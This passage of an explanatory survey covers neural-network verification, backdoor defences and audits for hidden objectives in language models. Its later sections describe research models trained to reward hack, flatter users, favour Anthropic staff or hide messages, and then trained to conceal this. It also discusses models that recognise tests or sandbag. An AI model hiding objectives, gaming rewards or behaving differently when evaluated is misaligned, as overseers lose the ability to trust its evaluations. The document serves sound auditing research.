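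Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh, and they don't discuss the Haiku study, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the study's method works, a trained researcher can get the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours, although checking it may take longer. This is much faster than the work on Chinchilla. But somebody first has to train the substitute, and the method usually doesn't work.

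Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that go with a property such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This is also a perturbation experiment, and it can go wrong in similar ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that even edits along a single average direction produced unnatural activations. The dispute is therefore mainly about how large the units should be and whether researchers should try to explain the whole model, rather than about whether to intervene.

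Lindsey and colleagues argue for working from the bottom up because it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In the rhyming example, they had expected Haiku to improvise the last word when it got there, but the graph led them to the line break instead. Once someone has a hypothesis, they say, simpler tools may be enough to test it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in the other direction. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which, like the features in the Haiku study, break activations into a few active pieces at a time. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team has since turned to narrower goals that it can test. Failure is easy to see with such goals, because researchers can check whether a detector catches more harmful messages than its rival. But they can set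 a goal of this kind only for something they already know they want to detect, which was not the case for rhymes at the end of a line.

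## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked without being understood

A perturbation experiment shows only what happens on the prompts researchers tried. Some questions are about every input in a range, such as whether a network could ever indicate that the way is clear while another aircraft is flying straight towards the plane. Formal verification tries to answer such questions with a mathematical proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used it to get definite answers about a family of networks whose computation nobody had described.

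### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been storing its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

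The networks also give advice for situations that fall between the table's entries, so comparing them with the table can't show how they behave everywhere. Simulation can't either. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but by the 3/n rule, even passing that many random tests without a failure would only put the failure rate below about two in a million.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and checked them with a program called Reluplex. Seven of the ten were:

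| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
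| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

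There were 171 cases, counting each property separately for each network. Reluplex proved the property in 130, disproved it in 36 and ran out of time in five.

The proof about an approaching aircraft covers every distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and every direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, including combinations that nobody has simulated. It doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because a turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy the property. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other work to check that following the network's advice prevents collisions.

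Each refutation came with an input that breaks the property, and anyone can check that input by running the network. For the "weak left" property, the input exposed a disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers meant to correct it by retraining. The 35 refutations of the second property were harmless, because the property was mistaken in ruling out acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away.

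Katz and colleagues also asked how far an input could change without altering the network's advice. For one situation, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find that changing each input number by at most 0.05 could alter the advice. It then took about ten minutes to prove that changes of 0.025 or less could not.

### A proof in three cases

The method is easiest to follow on a network with one input and two units:

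f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

The function relu turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x can be any number from −2 to 3, and someone wants to prove that f(x) is never more than 1. Testing individual values of x can't prove this, because there are always more values between them.

A crude method is to calculate the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 2, the second term lies between 0 and 2. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too loose, because they combine values that the two terms never have at the same time. For example, a difference of 3 would require x to be 3 in the first term and 1 or less in the second.

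One can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases based on whether each unit is on (it passes on its sum) or off (it outputs zero).

| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, which is at most 1 |
| 1 to 3 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The fourth combination, with the first unit off and the second on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. So the maximum is 1, and three steps have proved it for infinitely many inputs. Each step is short because the network is a linear formula within each case, and the largest value of a linear formula is easy to find.

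### Avoiding 2^300 cases

Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, and each unit doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 10^73 years to check them all.

Verifiers can skip nearly all of these combinations. If two particular settings can't occur together, like the first unit off and the second on in the example, the verifier can rule out a quarter of all the combinations. Bounds also settle many units without splitting. If x is between 2 and 3, for instance, both units must be on. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds fixed all the others.

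Reluplex also delays splitting. It searches for a counterexample with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. A unit's output may temporarily be inconsistent with its input, and the program then repairs the inconsistency. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds. Proving the property about an approaching aircraft took 52,080 splits for 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

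General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds. Four logic solvers and a commercial optimisation program had four hours per question, and none answered more than three of the eight.

The best current verifiers combine case-splitting with straight-line bounds, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the example, when x is between −2 and 3, relu(x) never rises above the line 0.6(x + 2), and relu(x − 1) never falls below the line 0.6(x − 1). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so f(x) can't be more than 1.8. This is much tighter than the crude bound of 3 because this method uses the fact that both units depend on the same x.

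A single split at zero then completes the proof. Below zero, f(x) is 0. Above zero, relu(x) is exactly x and relu(x − 1) is at least x − 1, so the difference is at most 1. α,β-CROWN, the winning program in 2026, automatically adjusts the slopes of such lines to make the bounds as tight as it can.

### What the hardness results rule out

Shortcuts like these probably can't work for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Such a method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists have tried and failed to solve quickly, and most of them believe it doesn't exist.

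The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit is enough to compute

y = 1 − relu(1 − A − B − C)

which is 0 if A, B and C are all false and 1 otherwise. The values of y for all the conditions add up to the number of conditions only if the choice satisfies every one. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle.

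Explaining a network can be at least as hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied questions such as how few features of an input must change to alter a network's decision. For networks with several layers, these questions are intractable in the worst case. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham reached similar conclusions about finding circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their work but proposes a way to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

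A verifier with unlimited time could check every case, since the number of cases is finite, so none of these results is a limit in principle. The results also describe the worst case, and the networks people train may be much easier to check. Ladner and colleagues included 100 logic puzzles in the competition, each with up to 100 variables and translated into a network as in the NP-completeness proof. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible choices, but four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles. They could still fail on larger or harder ones.

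Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One set of problems in the competition came from a tool that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its function. The tool makes more units switch between on and off over the range of inputs being checked.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, although this can reduce accuracy. One classifier of small photographs was right about 84 percent of the time. For 66 percent of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was right 57 percent of the time, with proofs for 35 percent of the images.

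### Removing what nobody can detect

Cryptographic theory shows that someone who trains a model can in some cases give it hidden behaviour that an investigator with all the weights cannot detect without breaking standard encryption. The limit therefore applies only to investigators with realistic computing power. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, accept this result but argue that a defender can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

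Their methods build on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets 15 percent of its sums wrong, with the errors scattered at random. Someone who wants to know 7 + 9 picks a random number, say 35. She has the program compute 7 + 35, which is 42, and 9 − 35, which is −26, or 74 after adding 100. She then has it add 42 and 74, which gives 116, or 16 after dropping the first digit.

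Each of the three steps has about a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time. If she repeats the procedure with many random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will almost certainly be right. This works even if the program always gets 7 + 9 itself wrong, and she doesn't need to know whether it does.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to some learned models. If the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, a defender with only black-box access can work out the correct answer for one input from the model's answers to other inputs that she chooses at random. Whoever planted the hidden behaviour may have corrupted the answer to a particular input, but can't know which others she will try. An older defence tries only slight variations of the original input, so it fails if the hidden behaviour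 covers those too.

But the methods do depend on an assumption about the task's correct answers. An attacker can't violate this assumption by tampering with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. The right replies to a chatbot's users don't follow any known formula, so the methods can't yet protect a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

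The cryptographic result shows that hidden behaviour can be undetectable, but much of what people actually plant may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues cite many methods that detect or remove it in some cases, and describe a continuing contest in which neither attackers nor defenders are clearly winning.

In 2024, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two colleagues analysed this contest as a mathematical game and proved that defence is possible in some cases but not in others. Roughly, the defender can succeed if the model's task is simple enough for a program to learn efficiently from examples. In their game, the attacker chooses the task, but the input on which the model misbehaves is picked at random. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the task is random and the attacker chooses the input, which fits the case of a fraudster who wants one particular tax return to get through.

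Accidental faults may be hard to find, but nobody has used cryptography to conceal them, so the undetectability theorem is no reason to think that finding them is impossible.

### How far verification had come by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, using the same problems and computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of problems. In 2026, 13 verifiers competed on 30 sets.

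One of the 2026 sets had 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each with a 116-second limit. Three verifiers answered all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. The property that had taken 50 hours to prove in 2017 now took less than two minutes. Better methods and faster hardware had removed an obstacle that might have seemed to follow from NP-completeness.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The task was to determine whether certain small changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values, could alter its classification. α,β-CROWN proved in all 18 cases that they couldn't.

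Smaller networks were sometimes much harder to check. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, each with fewer than 2 million weights, the best verifier refuted 36 of 45 properties and left the other nine undecided. No verifier proved any of them. The difficulty also depends on how many inputs a property covers. The VGG-16 properties each concerned small changes to one image, whereas the ACAS Xu property that Reluplex could not resolve covered nearly every input its network could receive.

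Verification has made less progress with transformers. One set of problems uses two image transformers, which its contributors kept small because transformers are hard to verify. These networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 100,000 times as many.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether slightly changing the numbers that represent a short text could alter a model's next token. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The method's guarantee that the token won't change depends on a safety factor that they chose by experiment. With a factor of 2, they found no false guarantees in 150 checks on GPT-2, which is good evidence that the method works but not a proof. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of inputs the method could certify at one setting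 from 54 to 40 percent.

Even an ordinary verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the rounding errors didn't guarantee correct results. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the competition's winner. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

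Two researchers used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to write most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it in the main part of the competition. They could judge it without following its code, by using problems with known answers and by testing counterexamples.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Every proof in the competition began with a precise condition on a network's inputs and outputs. Such conditions were fairly easy to write for ACAS Xu, because distances and speeds are already numbers and the system can give only five pieces of advice. Even so, the second property in the table described behaviour that the networks didn't need to have.

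Conditions about language are harder to state. One set of problems in the competition used two small networks that classify sentences. The first recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the second deals with medical questions. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, used another model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The verifiers had to check the property that the network puts every point in the box in the right class. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property for 418 boxes and refuting it for 662.

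The box is a rather poor substitute for "every sentence with the same meaning". A new rewording may fall outside it, so a proof doesn't cover all the ways of asking the question. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a refutation may not matter to any user. And the proof doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers.

Nobody has even a rough substitute of this kind for "this model is not deceptive". Deceiving someone means, roughly, telling them something you believe is false in order to mislead them. To state this as a property of a network, a researcher would have to specify which outputs count as assertions, which activations count as believing them false, and what it means for a computation to aim at misleading someone.

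Researchers can specify narrower conditions, for example that a model never gives a particular answer to any question on a fixed list. But a model could meet any number of these conditions and still deceive people in ways they don't cover. More computing power would help researchers check a model against a definition of deception, but they would still have to write that definition themselves.

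## The hidden-objective audits: one model, several levels of access

Nobody knows how to write "this model is not deceptive" as a condition that a verifier could check. Auditors can still search a model for deception and other hidden problems, but if they find nothing, the model may be harmless or the search may have been poor. Researchers can test the search by planting a hidden objective in a model and giving that model to auditors. Because the researchers know the objective, they can measure how often auditors find it and whether more access helps.

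### Four teams and one secret

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, then trained it to conceal that objective.

During post-training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. Reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which reward models favour things users don't want, and chatbots start putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. A user who asked such a chatbot about the chocolate might get a plausible excuse that didn't mention the scoring.

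Four teams investigated Marks and colleagues' model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho attribute the difference to access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send inputs and read outputs.

The team that failed lacked both the training data and the weights, so comparing it with the other teams can't show how much of their success came from reading the data and how much from analysing the model's internals. Separating the two would take at least one team with only the data and another with only the weights. Four teams are also very few. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

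Access to the training data could make a test like this much easier. Marks and colleagues' experiment inspired a method of planting a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it, and an auditor who could search those documents might simply find the description. A developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would have no such documents to search.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

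People can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh every time. They gave it 56 models to investigate, which they made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattering every user, were easy to notice. Others appeared only in certain conversations. One model slightly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, and another responded to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

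The researchers trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The stricter method also penalised the original versions, which contained the confessions.

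The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 combinations of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
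|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports of 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that makes it act as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it start its answer with words the agent chose. These techniques helped a great deal when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results, but none helped when the agent had to think of the inputs itself.

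The five tools that used activations did less well. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

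The agent in the first row of the table had everything a chat window offers and still failed almost two times out of three, so these results don't mean that a chat window is enough for auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box because they reveal nothing about the activations, but the tools require an interface that accepts raw text or lets the auditor write part of the model's answer. A developer can allow ordinary queries without providing such an interface.

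The best tools may also have worked partly by recovering training material. Text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models. These models had learned the behaviour from documents, and the tool made them write more documents. Another model had learned from conversations to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts.

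An auditor may therefore be able to learn some of what is in the training data without seeing it. This mostly failed on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession. The average success rate for that group was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why a good tool may not help

Several tools produced relevant evidence when researchers tested them in isolation, but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and looked through the investigations for its causes.

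The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it without a helper. When it could prefill the start of the model's response, it often used words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. The ready-made test conversations mostly concerned dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage. When the agent had read reports on these conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them, and half the time it was checking ideas from the reports. It missed behaviours that it would normally have found. Steering towards honesty, which adds a pattern to the model's activations to make it franker, often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.

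Even when the agent saw good evidence, it sometimes failed to think of the right explanation. In the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was copying the test answers into its solutions. Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor met a similar difficulty, since complete recordings helped little without the right idea of what to look for.

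But internal evidence did sometimes give the agent the idea. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered in only one of 16 attempts that a certain model was biased against regulating AI. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, and 15 times with the helper versions of prefilling and text completion.

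Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might use all of these tools better. But the benchmark was also easier than a real audit, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model it investigated had a planted behaviour. Without models that had no planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one.

### Citing evidence from the wrong case

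Readers of an audit report may be impressed by references to a model's internals whether or not these support the conclusions. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* by giving an AI auditor internal evidence from another case.

The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, read passages from laws and policies on AI and reported on the obligations, rights and gaps in each. Yoo paired each of 60 passages with each of ten combinations of evidence, which produced 600 reports. Some combinations included entries about what happened inside a different model, Gemma 2 2B, when it processed the passage. Reviewers then scored a selection of the reports from 1 to 5.

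| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence made the reports look better documented, with about ten citations each instead of four. But the reports were no more correct, and the passage supported their claims less well. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful, perhaps partly because the combined package had about seven times as many items as the quotations and notes alone.

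When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong case, the auditor still cited it nearly ten times per report. Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of these 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the right answer by reading the passage, and it then cited irrelevant activations in support.

The passage in this task already contained the answer, so internal evidence could add little. It might matter much more in a search for a hidden objective. Both models were also small, and a better auditor might notice that the evidence didn't match the case. But anyone who receives an audit report could ask for the same check, in which somebody swaps in evidence from another case. If the conclusions and citations hardly change, the original evidence did little to support them.

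### Necessary and insufficient

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should always have at least black-box access, mainly because nothing else shows how the finished model behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ greatly in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who sees only the data can't tell which one the developer produced. They also favor black-box tests because these reveal little about how the developer built the model and can be reused when the design changes.

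Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Trying inputs can show that a fault exists but not that there is none. They take the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare answers. With white-box access, she could also check whether any classifier can detect from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If none could, the chatbot would be unlikely to be adjusting its answers in this way. (It would still be possible, because the model might store the information in a form that her classifiers can't read.)

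They also want auditors to be able to retrain models. Developers train models not to use certain harmful abilities, but an ability may return after further training on a few examples. An auditor who can try this will learn whether the ability is gone or only suppressed.

These positions are compatible, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* agrees that outputs alone don't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which promoted posts that provoked strong emotions. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the training objective could have asked about the weighting earlier.

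Researchers disagree about how much further access should go. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need everything that went into a model. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, where the claim and the required confidence determine what evidence the auditor needs beyond queries. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit can do harm by making people trust a system that nobody has properly examined.

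Developers who refuse more access have some good reasons. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator could work out a model's size and details of its design from its output probabilities. One who could retrain the model and study its safety filters would learn how to get around them. An evaluator who worked for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access, accept that many of the details should stay confidential.

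Casper and colleagues reply that developers can let auditors run their own analyses without copying the weights, either remotely or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Other industries already combine inspection with secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Even with these safeguards, developers might refuse an audit because, as Casper and colleagues note, it could expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits.

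In 2021, while lobbying the European Union about its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Whether such tests are enough depends on what the auditor wants to know, and researchers can measure this for particular questions.

### Three audits with access, data and compute varied together

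Goyal and colleagues made such measurements for three kinds of audit. In each, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or probabilities, then its activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

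The first audit measured fairness by having the probe estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the 15-point gap between approval rates of 60 and 45 percent. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. For probes of at least moderate size, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while giving the probe more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

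More queries help here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With the approval rates above, an auditor who counted approvals among 50 people from each group would typically misestimate the gap by about 0.10. With 5,000 people from each group, the typical error would be about 0.01. Seeing the activations would do little to reduce this sampling error, so developers can withhold them without preventing this kind of audit, as long as they allow enough queries.

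In the second audit, the developer might cheat by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one it received. It would choose the substitute so that the answer changed but still looked plausible. The probe had to distinguish honest responses from false ones, and the researchers scored it by the chance that it rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

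A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had, because the answer alone doesn't show which input it came from. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score added 0.08 and the activations nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still contained information about the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries helped once the probe could see more than the answer, but only up to about 100 per model.

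Access was therefore decisive in the second audit, although even full access gave an average score of only about 0.7. The developer in the experiment supplied real activations from the substitute input. A more determined developer might invent activations to match the question, which would be harder to detect, though also more difficult to carry out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

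The third audit looked for lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the developer's instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe was given the question and the answer but not the instructions. Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of score as before, this time to measure how well the probe distinguished lies from honest answers.

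| What the probe could see | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor without activations could make up most of the difference by collecting 30 times as many examples, but on average she would still do slightly worse than one with a single layer and only 100 examples. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could have given this auditor nearly all the benefit of full access by allowing access to one layer.

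The trade-off between examples and access also depended on the model. Using only the text of the answers, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the exception in that deeper layers continued to help and more examples could make up for missing activations. An access rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training examples. In one kind, the model falsely denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the second kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

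More access or more examples sometimes made these results worse. The probes had probably learned to recognise signs that somebody had told the model to lie, rather than signs of lying itself. An auditor who saw only the 0.99 score would have had good reason to trust a detector that missed many real lies.

The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and all three used the same general kind of probe. A better method might get more from the same access, so the figures aren't an upper limit on what auditors can do. They do show that a demand for "full access" may exceed what one audit needs and still leave another without enough data.

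### When a model recognises the test

Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box tests of an AI system are guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice, unlike tests of human employees, who can pretend. In 2026, Cen and other researchers tested for cheating developers. A model may also mislead auditors without its developer's help, by behaving differently when it judges that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

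Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joe Needham and others, whose title states its main finding: *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the 3/n rule gives too low a limit.

For 10,000 clean tests, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.03 percent. Suppose the model recognised 90 percent of the tests and behaved perfectly in those. Only the other 1,000 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit would rise to 0.3 percent. If it recognised every test, the tests would set no limit. The auditor usually doesn't know what share the model recognised, so she can't correct for it.

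Two of the behaviours in AuditBench depended on what the model believed about its situation. These were the favouritism towards researchers at Anthropic and the hiding of messages about AI welfare in its output, which the model did only when it believed it was producing training data for other models. A test that doesn't create the right belief will miss such behaviour even if the model isn't trying to hide anything from auditors.

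An auditor can try to make her tests look more like ordinary use, perhaps by copying real conversations. With white-box access, she may also be able to change how the model represents its situation. Tian Hua and colleagues built a model that showed evaluation awareness, and in 2025 they published a method for steering such models to act as they would in ordinary use. But steering can also make models produce false confessions, as it did in AuditBench.

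A model may also perform badly on purpose when someone measures its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 audit, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that concealed their abilities.

### Secrets that nobody planted

In all these experiments, people planted the behaviour that the auditors were trying to find. This gives researchers an answer to check the auditors' findings against, but it is also a weakness, because a planted behaviour may be unlike problems that arise by accident.

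An objective planted on purpose may well be easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to research showing that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A bad tendency that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. The auditors in these games also know there is something to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't and has to decide when to stop looking.

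In other respects, a planted behaviour may be harder to find than an accidental fault, which a model might describe if asked, because researchers trained these models not to disclose what was planted. Nobody knows which planted behaviour most resembles a future problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. An AI model searched 11,060 records of the agent's investigations for unexpected behaviour and found that some audited models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's reply as well. This happened in about a fifth of the records, almost always with models that had received the stricter training against confession.

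The fault was visible in the outputs and traceable to the training data. In about 11 percent of the examples for the stricter training, the answer the model was supposed to learn from was a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In a test of the worst affected model, the share of responses with an apparent invented reply fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the few that remained were false alarms. This fault was easy to recognise once someone looked at the conversations, but a slight, unintended political bias would have been much harder to find in the same way.

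## Closed models seen through an interface and open-weight models in hand

The researchers who planted secrets in Llama 3.3 70B could do so because it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Most leading commercial models are closed. Their developers keep the weights private and let customers send prompts and read answers through a programming interface, or API. Outsiders have still worked out some exact facts about closed models from what the APIs return.

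### Measuring a model from its scores

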